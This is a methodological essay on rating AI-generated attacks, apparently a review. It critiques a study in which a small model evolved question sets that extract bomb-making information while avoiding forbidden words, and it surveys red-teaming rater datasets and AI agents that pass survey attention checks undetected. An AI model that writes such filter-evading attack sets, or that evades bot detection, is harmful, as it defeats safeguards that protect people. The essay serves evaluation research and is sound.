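According to the paper, the sets made after five rounds were the most deceptive, and ten rounds were too many. The researchers compared the stages with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks the values from several independent groups together and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. The result was significant in both phases, which means that at least one stage differs from another. The test doesn't show which stages differ, or whether the *gap* differs between stages. The gap after five rounds is 0.07 of a point larger than the baseline gap, and the paper reports no test of that difference.

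The filter makes the comparison even harder. It removed one of the 19 baseline sets, 11 of the 22 sets from the five-round instructions and one of the 19 from the ten-round instructions. The five-round sets received the highest ratings, but those ratings cover only the half that followed the rule.

It is unclear how removing these sets affected the result. They had high ratings, so keeping them would probably have raised the five-round average. But instructions that lead a model to write "bomb" half the time may also lead it to come very close to the word the other half, which would make the remaining sets look suspicious without breaking the rule. Getting 100 usable sets would require generating about 200 with the five-round instructions and about 106 with either of the others, a difference the ratings don't reflect.

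The same imbalance affects the paper's conclusion about keywords. Suresh Kumar and Cummings take the higher ratings of the sets with a forbidden word (5.22 against 4.23) as a sign of how strongly people react to it. They may well be right, but 11 of the 13 sets with the word came from the five-round instructions, compared with 11 of the 47 without it, so the one-point difference mixes the effect of the word with the effect of the stage. Showing one group a set with the word and another group the same set with a vaguer term would separate the two effects.

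The paper reports an error rate of 18.6% for the generator, which is 13 divided by all 70 sets. But ten of the 70 sets were handwritten controls, so the rate should be calculated over the 60 generated sets, which gives 21.7%. That average describes none of the stages well, since their rates were about 5%, 50% and 5%.

A more basic limit is that all the sets from a stage came from one version of the instructions, and the paper describes one evolutionary run. The researchers therefore compared only three texts, and a second run might have produced a good tenth-round version and a poor fifth. They attribute the fall after ten rounds to over-optimisation, which here would mean that the program kept raising its own score after the score had stopped matching what people perceive. This is a familiar problem and a plausible explanation, but to support it the researchers would need to show that the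 program's score kept rising while the human ratings fell, preferably over several runs.

### Do the tests fit the design?

Every participant rated sets from all three stages, and each stage had its own sets. The paper doesn't specify whether the unit of analysis was the set or the participant, though its description suggests the set. If so, the Kruskal–Wallis test is a fair choice because no set belongs to two stages, but it doesn't account for the same people rating sets from every stage.

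If each data point was a person's average for a stage, the test is the wrong one, because the groups contain the same people. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* recommends the Friedman test in that case. This test ranks each person's scores separately, so a generally suspicious participant doesn't distort the comparison.

Even with the Friedman test, a second problem would remain, because the sets are only a sample. The 11 five-round sets may have happened to be more alarming than the next 11 would be. He and Lee (2022), in *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli*, simulated experiments to measure how much this can matter. In each experiment, the same people responded to two conditions that used different items but didn't really differ. A sound test should report a difference in 5% of such experiments.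 With 50 people and 12 or 24 items per condition, a test on each person's averages reported one in 19% to 32%.

Adding people didn't reduce the false alarms, which were between 11% and 21% with 25 participants. With more people, the test measures the accidental difference between two particular groups of items more precisely, so it is more likely to report that difference as significant. Fixing this requires more items, or a model that allows for variation among both people and items. The model that He and Lee recommend kept false alarms at around 6%. Their simulated answers were yes or no, so the percentages won't carry over exactly to a seven-point scale, but the validation study's 52 people and 11 to 18 sets per stage are very close to the design they examined. The validation paper mentions no model that allows for both kinds of variation.

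It also reports no agreement coefficient. *Membrane* had only three raters but reports a Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for three or more raters, of 0.56 for whether a request would cause harm. Suresh Kumar and Cummings had 52 ratings per set, a much better basis for calculating agreement. Without a coefficient, a reader can't tell whether a middling average means that raters had mild doubts or that they were split, as they were on the bakery's allergy questions.

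### Standard deviations that don't add up

For the ten-round sets, the paper's standard deviation and p-value can't both be right. The paper reports an average gap of 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If these figures describe 18 sets, every gap must have been positive, because the lowest value possible with that average and spread is about 0.1. A Wilcoxon test on 18 positive differences gives a p-value of 0.0002 or less, depending on the method, but the paper reports 0.006. The mismatch is worse if the unit is the 52 people.

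A common explanation for such small numbers is that they are standard errors. The standard deviation describes how widely the data spread, and the standard error describes how precisely they estimate the average (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values, so it is always smaller. According to *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, which looks at studies in sports medicine, researchers in many fields print one where they should print the other.

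If that happened here, the true standard deviations for the baseline and ten-round sets would be about 0.30 and 0.34, which is more believable. This doesn't explain everything, since gaps with that spread would still typically give a p-value near 0.001. The 0.71 for the five-round sets is also odd, because it equals the average gap beside it and is about ten times the other two reported standard deviations. It could be correct, or it could be a copying error. The researchers say they will release the survey data once a journal accepts the paper, which should quickly settle the question.

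The main pattern still holds. Under all three versions of the instructions, people with no special training rated the sets about half a point more suspicious than the individual questions in them. A small model can therefore write question sets that avoid the obvious word and still make ordinary readers somewhat uneasy. The counts of broken rules are also reliable, and they are a useful warning, because the researchers had to discard 13 sets even though they used software that constrains a model's output.

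The researchers set out to learn whether their questions "appeared to be human-generated", but they never asked participants that and had no human-written attacks to compare them with. The study therefore does not establish whether the sets resemble what a human attacker would write.

### The order of the five questions

In phase 2, the survey program shuffled the five questions in each set but kept the original order in 14% of cases, or about seven of each set's 52 ratings if spread evenly. The order made a significant difference for the baseline sets (p = 0.001) and the five-round sets (p = 0.008), but not for the ten-round sets. The paper concludes that people responded to the model's original order, apparently by finding it more suspicious. That makes sense if the questions build on each other, for example by asking about ingredients, then quantities, then heat.

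The harmless sets complicate this explanation. The paper reports that they got *higher* ratings when shuffled than in "the LLM ordering", which presumably means the order in which the researchers wrote them, since people wrote those sets and no language model ordered them. Raters may find jumbled questions odd and therefore suspicious. If so, shuffling itself raises ratings, which could partly hide the effect of a deliberate sequence in the generated sets. The paper doesn't give the size of any of these differences, and seven ratings per set is not many to estimate them from.

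The shuffling also affects the main results, because 86% of the phase 2 ratings were given to shuffled sets, whereas a real assistant or moderator would receive the questions in the sender's order. If the original order does make baseline and five-round sets more suspicious, their true gaps are somewhat larger than 0.64 and 0.71.

### GPT-4o as a substitute participant

Finally, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the same questions that each of the 52 participants had seen. It answered three times, and they averaged its answers. They compared the people's averages with the model's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions in the share of values at or below any point on the scale. The distributions differed in both phases (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). GPT-4o's averages clustered near the centre, while people's varied far more. Suresh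 Kumar and Cummings conclude that using a model in place of people on a subjective question loses significant information.

The conclusion is probably right, but this comparison could hardly have come out differently. It compares 52 people, some trusting and some suspicious, with one model run 52 times. In phase 2 the model rated the same 70 sets each time, with only the order of the questions changing. Suppose its answers to the same set vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging three answers reduces this to 0.35, and averaging over 70 sets reduces it to 0.04. The 52 averages would be almost identical even if each answer were as good as a person's.

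Better evidence comes from comparing the spread of survey answers question by question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) did this for several large datasets. In one, SocSci210, the typical standard deviation of a model's answers was about half that of people's (a ratio of 0.49), and the model's answers had the narrower spread on 92.4% of the outcomes. On 28 outcomes, it gave the same answer every time. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found something similar in shopping decisions. Several models predicted fairly well which combinations of brand and promotion people would prefer, but not how much people would differ.

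Some of GPT-4o's caution may come from the answer format, because it rated the bomb questions on a numeric scale. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models as survey respondents, cites earlier work in which models produced unrealistic distributions when asked directly for a number. The distributions became more realistic when the models answered in their own words and a program matched each answer to the closest point on the scale.

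A team that wants to save money on raters would learn more from checking whether GPT-4o ranks the 70 sets in the same order as people do. A model whose ratings didn't vary across its 52 runs could still match the human ranking, and could then at least pick out the weakest sets before anyone pays for human ratings. The researchers had the data to check this, since people and GPT-4o rated the same sets, but the paper reports only the overall distributions.

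## How raters differ from one another

Suppose the bakery asks five people to rate six question sets for deceptiveness on its scale from 1 to 7. Each of the other raters differs from Rater A for only one reason.

| Set | A | B: needs more evidence | C: a baker | D: holds a different view | E: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrup, spices, oven heat | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Allergies and ingredients | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
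| Ingredient list for a school | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Storage and suppliers | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Raising agents and resting times | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Opening hours (a real customer) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

B has a higher threshold than A, so B's ratings are two points lower except where the scale doesn't go that low. But B never ranks two sets in the opposite order from A. C, a baker, agrees with A except about raising agents, because C knows how much of the formula those answers would reveal. D thinks anybody may ask what is in their food, so D sees nothing suspicious in either set about ingredients. E wasn't reading properly, and E's differences from A follow no pattern.

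C's and D's ratings look similar, since both agree with A on most sets and disagree sharply with A on one kind of set. The bakery can tell C and D apart by explaining what the raising agents reveal. A's ratings will probably become more like C's, but no fact about gingerbread will change D's mind. To find E, the bakery can ask everyone to rate some sets again a week later. B, C and D should give much the same answers as before, and E probably won't.

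A yes-or-no question would hide most of these differences. If a rating of 4 or more counts as a yes, B and E each disagree with A on three of the six sets. The bakery couldn't tell from those answers that B shares A's judgment and E has none. Real raters also combine several of these differences, so the patterns are never this clear.

### Thresholds

One strict rater can lower agreement a lot. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) had a model write disinformation attacks based on false claims that fact-checkers had collected in the United States and India. They sent the attacks to four models, and a GPT-4o judge scored the outputs from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant a refusal, a 3 an unobjectionable answer, and a 4 or 5 a probable or actual policy violation, which counted as a successful attack. To check the judge, four of the researchers scored 200 outputs, with two researchers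 for each country.

Agreement between the judge and the two human coders, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.962 for the American sample but only 0.650 for the Indian one. One coder for India matched the judge perfectly, so the other, stricter coder caused the whole shortfall. If the judge counted 80 of the 100 Indian outputs as successes, the stricter coder needed to reject only about 20 of them to bring kappa about that low.

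When the researchers moved the cutoff from 4 to 3, kappa rose to 0.985. The strict coder had evidently given a 3 to outputs that the others scored 4 or 5, while all three agreed almost completely on which outputs were refusals. This pattern explains the disagreement, but it doesn't justify the lower cutoff, which would count unobjectionable answers as successful attacks. It also doesn't show that the strict coder was wrong about where a violation begins.

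Deceptiveness ratings probably depend even more on thresholds, because the question resembles lie detection, which people do badly. In a 2006 review, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people's average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. In a 2008 review, they found that people vary more in how readily they suspect a lie than in how well they detect one.

Suppose two people each read 50 attacks and 50 genuine enquiries. The trusting rater flags 20 attacks and 5 genuine enquiries, and the suspicious rater flags 45 attacks and 30 genuine enquiries. Both classify 65 of the 100 items correctly. They are also equally skilled by the standard measure of signal detection theory, which separates a rater's skill from their threshold for flagging. But because one flags 25 items and the other 75, they must disagree on at least 50. If they had read only the attacks, the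 suspicious rater would have seemed more than twice as perceptive.

Later work has mostly been about why people do so badly at detecting deception. They may look for the wrong signs, or the right signs may be weak. Pfründer and colleagues favour the second explanation, because their participants changed stories in the directions that theories of deception predict. For example, to make a true story look false, participants reduced features typical of real memories, such as sensory detail. People may therefore know more about deception than their detection scores suggest, although this evidence comes from attempts to fool a single classifier.

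Truth-default theory holds that people believe others until something makes them suspicious. If so, validation studies may overstate how suspicious an attack would look in ordinary use, because raters have been asked to look for deceit. Their position is more like that of a moderator whose job is to find attacks than that of a shop assistant answering customers' emails.

The 54% figure doesn't apply to machine-generated sets, because they have no human author who is either lying or telling the truth. Raters probably still differ in how readily they become suspicious, but estimating the size of such differences takes far more ratings per item than most datasets have.

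### How much raters vary, and along which lines

DICES, a dataset from Google researchers, has enough ratings per conversation to study how raters differ. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, and later dropped 19 of the raters for poor work. A separate pool of 173 people in the United States and India rated another 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In every conversation a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and the raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

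The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems for each of the 350 conversations, and a single yes marked the conversation as unsafe. This rule magnifies small differences between raters. A rater who wrongly answers yes to 0.5% of the questions will call about 8% of harmless conversations unsafe, if the errors are independent. At an error rate of 2%, the figure is about 28%.

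Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of the dataset with Bayesian multilevel models, which jointly estimate how unsafe each conversation tends to look and how readily each rater calls things unsafe. On the model's underlying scale, the standard deviation was about 0.85 across raters and about 0.89 across conversations, so ratings depended nearly as much on the rater as on the conversation. If a typical rater has a 30% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, a rater one standard deviation more suspicious has about a 63% chance, and a rater one standard deviation less suspicious has about a 9% chance.

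Some of these differences follow demographic lines. In one conversation, a user mentions looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. This looks like a sincere difference of view, but Homan and colleagues chose the conversation to illustrate their point, so it isn't typical.

Over the whole dataset, when the model treated each characteristic separately, the odds of a less safe rating were about 3.1 times as high for South Asian raters as for White raters (95% interval 2.2 to 4.4). For East Asian raters they were about half as high (0.53, interval 0.36 to 0.77). Women's odds were 1.25 times men's, but the interval of 0.98 to 1.59 includes no difference. (These ratios are only a rough guide, because the researchers used a probit model, whose coefficients don't convert exactly into odds.)

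When the model included combinations of characteristics, race by itself mattered much less and some combinations stood out. Being both East Asian and a woman multiplied the odds by a further 0.47 (interval 0.23 to 0.93). The effect of race also depended on the content. Indigenous raters' chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for harmless conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. A lower threshold alone would not explain this difference, because it would also have raised Indigenous raters' ratings of harmless conversations. However, the result rests on ten Indigenous raters.

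In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) examined whether members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. They divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else, so a result above 1 suggests a shared perspective. For the 350 conversations, White men had the highest ratio, 1.26 (0.218 divided by 0.173), and Asian women the lowest, 0.54 (0.073 divided by 0.134). Each of these two groups had nine members. Only the ratio for White men was still significant after correction for the number of tests.

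Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the agreement among White men to their choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". That can't be the whole explanation, because the agreement coefficient already discounts agreement that comes from a shared preference for one label. Age and gender alone made no significant difference to agreement, whereas Homan and colleagues found that younger raters said "unsafe" more often. These findings can both be true, since a group can be stricter than average without its members agreeing about which conversations are unsafe.

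Raters disagreed widely even within demographic groups, where agreement never rose above 0.24. In the model with the combined characteristics, individual raters still varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.81. Ratings differ between demographic groups, but a rater's group is a poor guide to that person's ratings. Recruiting from many groups keeps one group's view from dominating, but it doesn't make up for having too few raters.

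Which group seems out of line also depends on the standard of comparison. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied 0-to-4 ratings of AI-generated images. Among the images given each score, they calculated the share that trained experts had called unsafe. If this share rises steadily with the score, the scores track severity, even if the rater is unusually strict or lenient. For East Asian raters, the share didn't rise steadily between scores of 1 and 3. East Asian and Latino groups did worst on this measure, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups.

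When the researchers compared raters with the rest of the crowd instead of with the experts, Black raters scored lowest on both measures. A team that dropped its "least reliable" group would have dropped a different group depending on which standard it used. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude anyone.

In DICES, people wrote the provocations and raters judged a chatbot's replies, so applying the results to ratings of machine-generated attacks is an inference. That inference seems reasonable for the finding that individuals differ a lot, but it is much weaker for findings about particular groups, because group patterns can change from one dataset to the next. When Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed a second dataset, of offensive social media comments, age did affect agreement, as did the region where raters lived.

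### Matching raters to the group concerned

If people's backgrounds affect what they notice, a team can choose raters whose backgrounds fit the item. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) did this for 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a model break its safety rules. When the attack was meant to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, two members of that group rated the conversation. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, and professional fact-checkers rated those about public affairs.

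Two raters per conversation marked on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person with the same background read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

To test the matching, outsiders also rated some of the conversations about demographic groups. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. For the two rules combined, members found a breach in 45% of cases, but the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Even 39% looks too low, because the outsiders' rate was 41% for each rule separately. The true gap is probably closer to 4 points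 than 15.

In their explanations, group members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to contradict something hateful the user had said. If group members had only been stricter, they would have objected more often to both kinds of response. The two sets of raters seem to have noticed different things, which is a better argument for matching raters to the group than a gap of a few percentage points.

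The same principle applies to generated attacks that have no target group. Parents of allergic children could tell the bakery whether a real parent would ask the questions in the allergy set. They would be less useful for judging whether the answers would reveal the formula.

### What a rater needs to know

Experts and ordinary raters can reach very different results. A trust and safety expert also labelled each of the 350 DICES conversations, and a panel of five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

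Expertise may not explain all of this gap. These experts write the guidelines for raters, so they know what counts as a violation, but they may also just be stricter. The majority rule adds to the gap, because a conversation that 45% of raters call unsafe counts as safe.

Asking raters whether a machine wrote a text is a better test of expertise, because the researchers know the answer. Ordinary readers can hardly tell. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions correctly 50% to 52% of the time, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 participants couldn't reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news.

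Loth and colleagues also sorted their participants into "Skeptics" and "Believers", which seems to reflect another difference in thresholds. But participants averaged only about two judgments each, which is very little evidence for classifying them.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help raters much in telling AI-written text from human-written text. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which spine surgeons couldn't pick out AI-written personal statements, and another in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts judged whether the therapist in each transcript was a person or an AI. They were right 56% of the time, whereas always answering "AI" would have been right 67% of the time. They also barely agreed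 with each other, with a kappa of 0.11.

Experience with language models, however, makes a large difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave nine people the same 60 articles, half of them machine-written:

| Raters | Machine-written articles detected | Human-written articles wrongly flagged | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
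|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used models for writing | 56.7% | 51.7% | 4.03 |
| Five who often did | 92.7% | 4.0% | 4.39 |

The inexperienced raters were nearly as confident as the experienced ones but did barely better than guessing. They took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine, and thought that people wrote more grammatically than models. The experienced raters knew which words models overuse and that people make more grammatical errors. The majority vote of the five experienced raters was wrong on only one of 300 different articles, judged over five rounds.

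Nine raters are too few to show how common this skill is. Russell and colleagues first noticed one outstanding rater, then looked for four more with a similar background. These four did about as well, which suggests that the first result wasn't luck.

The skill can also go out of date. One of the five detected at least 86.7% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 16.7% when a newer model, o1-pro, wrote them. The rate fell to zero when the researchers told o1-pro to write more like a person. All the models in the study date from 2024, so a team using such raters today should first test them on text from the model that wrote its attacks.

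Suspicion about a text's content may also affect judgments of who wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 58.6% of AI-written fake news as AI-written, but only 44.6% of AI-written truthful news. If something similar happens with generated attacks, raters will also give badly disguised ones lower scores for naturalness.

Whether a rater is an expert therefore depends on the question. For the gingerbread sets, a baker should judge validity, a frequent user of language models should judge naturalness, and someone who answers customers every day should judge realism.

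### Noise or information?

Researchers have long treated disagreement between raters as a fault in the data, and try to remove it by clarifying instructions, collecting more ratings or excluding outlying raters. Others, including Aroyo and Chris Welty, argue that disagreement often contains information about the item or the people rating it. A majority vote discards that information, and the outvoted minority may include the people the harm would affect. Weidinger and colleagues accept much of this argument, but added a third rater because a safety test has to end in a clear recommendation.

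For a deceptiveness question, which position is better depends on what the ratings are for. If the bakery wants to know which of two sets is more deceptive, differences in raters' thresholds are noise. A and B rank the sets in the same order, so the two-point gap between their ratings reflects B's threshold rather than the gingerbread.

But suppose the bakery wants to know how often a set would get past human moderators, who report anything they would rate 5 or higher. If half of the raters give the set a 6 and half give it a 2, about half of the moderators will report it. If everyone gives it a 4, none will. The mean is 4 in both cases, so the bakery needs to know the spread of the ratings, which averaging removes.

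Neither position works well when raters differ in knowledge. If one baker and nine non-bakers judge whether the answers about raising agents would reveal the formula, a majority vote will probably give the wrong result. Recording the baker's judgment as a minority perspective is hardly better, because the baker is right. The bakery should recruit more bakers as raters.

The best reason to keep raters' disagreements is that they can reflect sincere differences of view, particularly on hate speech, where the targeted group has a special claim to be heard. It is harder to identify such a group for deceptiveness, but raters can still disagree about what counts as deceit. For example, a rival who asks honest questions without saying why hasn't lied, but some raters may still find this deceptive. If the bakery has a definition of deceit, it should give it to the raters. Otherwise, a split may mean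 that its question is unclear.

Removing errors can also remove sincere minority views. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, kept giving the same answer, or took an unusually short or long time. They checked these people's answers by hand before excluding 31 raters. A filter based only on disagreement could have excluded a sincere rater with an unusual view and kept a careless one who happened to choose the most popular answer.

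## How instructions, order and inattention change ratings

Rater A gave the bakery's allergy set a 5 for deceptiveness, but might have given it a 3 in another session if the instructions or the sets shown just before it had been different, or if A had been tired. These influences often shift all the raters' scores in the same direction, so recruiting more people doesn't average them out.

### Telling raters that attacks are present

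Suppose the bakery tells half its raters only that they will read customers' messages, and tells the other half that rivals wrote some of them. The uninformed raters flag 40% of the attacks and 10% of the genuine enquiries. The informed raters catch more of the attacks (69%), but they also flag three times as many genuine enquiries (30%).

Signal detection theory has one formula for skill and one for the threshold:

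d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of attacks that raters flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items they flag. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means raters need less evidence to flag an item. The uninformed raters had a d′ of 1.03 and a c of 0.77, and the informed raters had a d′ of 1.02 and a c of 0.01. The warning made raters more suspicious but no better at telling attacks from enquiries. If the informed raters had flagged 69% of the attacks and still only 10% of the enquiries, their d′ would have been 1.78.

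Both formulas need genuine items in the batch. With a seven-point scale, a team can instead calculate how often a randomly chosen attack gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen genuine item, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%, and the figure stays the same if a rater scores every item one point higher.

In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people role-played managing 50 emails, and half of them knew the study was about phishing. Those people handled the phishing emails better and took longer to decide. They were better at telling phishing from genuine emails, but no more inclined to call an email phishing. Their results would therefore overstate how well ordinary users handle phishing.

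Bad News, an online game in which people play a producer of fake news, has mostly made players more suspicious of news in general without making them better at telling true news from false. *Re-examining the bad news game* re-analyses the available experiments and reports this pattern in all but two. In one experiment with 198 people, suspicion rose by 0.47 standard deviations, while discrimination improved by a non-significant 0.09. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a similar result and adds that players may only have used the rating scale differently, without finding the news less believable.

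Specific training can work better than a general warning. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that d′ rose by 0.36 after analysts studied 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, with no significant change in threshold. A team that wants more accurate ratings should probably teach raters what to look for instead of just warning them.

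Even after an explicit warning, people make many mistakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, people whose clips included a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) noticed something odd no more often than people who saw only genuine clips (32.9% against 34.1%). Of those warned that at least one clip was fake, 21.6% picked only the fake, and nearly half picked several clips. Among those who picked a single clip, about 40% were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the warned and unwarned groups answered different questions, so the experiment can't separate a change in how readily people call a clip fake from a change in how well they tell fake clips from genuine ones.

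### The share of attacks in the batch

Raters also form an idea of how common attacks are, and they should use it. If one message in five is an attack, "attack" is the better guess only when the evidence for it is more than four times as strong as the evidence against it. If four in five are attacks, the rater should say "attack" unless the evidence against it is more than four times as strong as the evidence for it.

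The share of attacks in a batch can strongly affect ratings. If 20% of the batch are attacks, a rater with a d′ of 1.03 who knows the share and wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag about 20% of the attacks and 3% of the genuine enquiries. If 80% are attacks, the same rater should flag 97% of the attacks and 80% of the enquiries.

Language models behave roughly this way when asked whether a text is AI-written. *Represented but misread* (2026) made 72 comparisons between a model's answers when told that 20% of the texts were AI-written and its answers when told 80%. The threshold moved towards "AI" at the higher share in 48 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share it was told. In the 14 comparisons where answers were not this uniform at either share, the threshold shifted reliably every time, but sensitivity (d′) shifted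 reliably in only three.

How rarity shifts people's judgments is harder to predict. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. But in 2018 David Levari and colleagues found that as unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have accepted earlier. Deceptiveness is a matter of degree, so rating it may be more like Levari's task than Wolfe's.

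A team comparing two generators should show raters the same share of attacks for both and keep that share steady through the session. Suresh Kumar and Cummings's raters saw mostly generated attacks, and they might have judged an ambiguous set more generously in a batch of mostly genuine questions.

### Order and contrast

The order of questions about an item can affect its ratings. In an experiment described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people labelled tweets for hate speech and for offensive language on separate screens. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they called offensive hardly changed (35.4% and 33.8%), so a habit of saying yes to the first question doesn't fully explain the difference. The paper also notes that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than questions about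 facts. These effects are therefore a greater concern for a question like "does this seem deceptive?" than for one like "does the word 'recipe' appear?"

An item's rating also depends on the other items raters see. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci showed that people fit their ratings to the range of things they are judging, so a mildly nosy set of questions looks more innocent among blatant attacks than among questions about opening hours. A few practice items ranging from harmless to blatant give raters a common idea of the ends of the scale before their answers count.

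Shuffling the items separately for each rater evens out the influence of the preceding item. Suppose an item's rating drops by half a point whenever it follows a blatant attack, and a quarter of the items are blatant attacks. In a fixed order, an item placed after a blatant attack loses half a point from every rater. With separate shuffles, each ordinary item loses about an eighth of a point on average, so ordinary items can be compared fairly. The questions within each item can stay in a fixed order, since shuffling them changed some of the ratings in Suresh Kumar and Cummings's study.

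### Fatigue and distress

Tired raters tend to take shortcuts, such as giving the same middling answer over and over. Suppose attacks average 5.5 and control items 2 when raters pay attention. If a fifth of the ratings late in the session are automatic 4s, the gap between the late averages shrinks from 3.5 to 2.8, and the attacks look better disguised than they are. Shorter sessions and breaks should help, and shuffling spreads the remaining effect evenly over the items. If every rater sees the items in the same order, a team can't tell whether ratings changed near the end because the raters were tired or because the items were milder.

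Attack datasets can also harm the raters who read them. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI earned less than $2 an hour, and that one of them had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. Raters should know what they will read before they agree to the work, and should be able to skip an item or stop without losing pay.

Letting raters skip items changes the data. Suppose 20 people see a violent item. Fifteen give it an average of 5, and the other five, who would have given it a 7, skip it because they find it too upsetting. The published mean is then 5.0 instead of 5.5. Letting people skip is still worthwhile, but a team should report how many skipped each item.

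### Asking the same rater twice

Showing raters some items a second time reveals how much of their disagreement is noise. Suppose each rater has a firm view of every item but answers against that view 10% of the time, by misreading or misclicking. On a yes-or-no question, a rater will repeat the earlier answer for 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²). Two raters with identical views will also agree on 82%. If they agree on only 65%, the other 17 points must come from stable differences between them, such as different thresholds or knowledge.

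Repeated items must come late enough that raters have forgotten their first answers, otherwise the test measures memory. Repeating one item in ten adds little work, but Gavin Abercrombie, Verena Rieser and Dirk Hovy found in a 2023 review that text-labelling studies rarely report how consistent raters are with their own earlier answers.

### What attention checks miss

An attention check is an item with an obvious correct response, such as an instruction to select "disagree", that researchers hide among the real questions. It catches people who click without reading, but not a rater who reads every line and gives the deceptiveness question no thought. Passing one also no longer proves that the respondent is a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that filled in surveys by itself and passed 99.8%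 of standard attention checks across 6,000 trials.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests meant to expose AI agents that answer surveys, and also gave the tests to 211 people in person. Some tests were useless because neither people nor agents failed them, and others were worse because more than 16% of the people failed. Five worked well. One looked at typing patterns, one asked for knowledge that models have but few people do, two hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and one was the bot filter reCAPTCHA.

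Of the people, 2.4% failed any of the five tests, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. An agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance was never caught, but it needed 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

Typing patterns were the most useful sign, but a rater who only clicks on numbers doesn't type anything. One short open question would fix that. Xu and Malkin asked 250 people "What's the shape of a red ball?" in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). Most people they suspected of using a language model answered "sphere" or "spherical", and most others said "round" or "circle".

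### Raters who ask a chatbot

Human raters can also get their answers from a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) first measured this in June 2023, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained for the purpose, they estimated that a language model had helped with 33% to 46% of the summaries. A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a rate of about a third on Prolific.

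They then tested precautions against AI use on 720 people. Asking people directly not to use AI, combined with blocking copy and paste or showing the text as an image, cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to about 16%. Gently asking people to use their own words had no significant effect. Asking people afterwards whether they had used AI wasn't reliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

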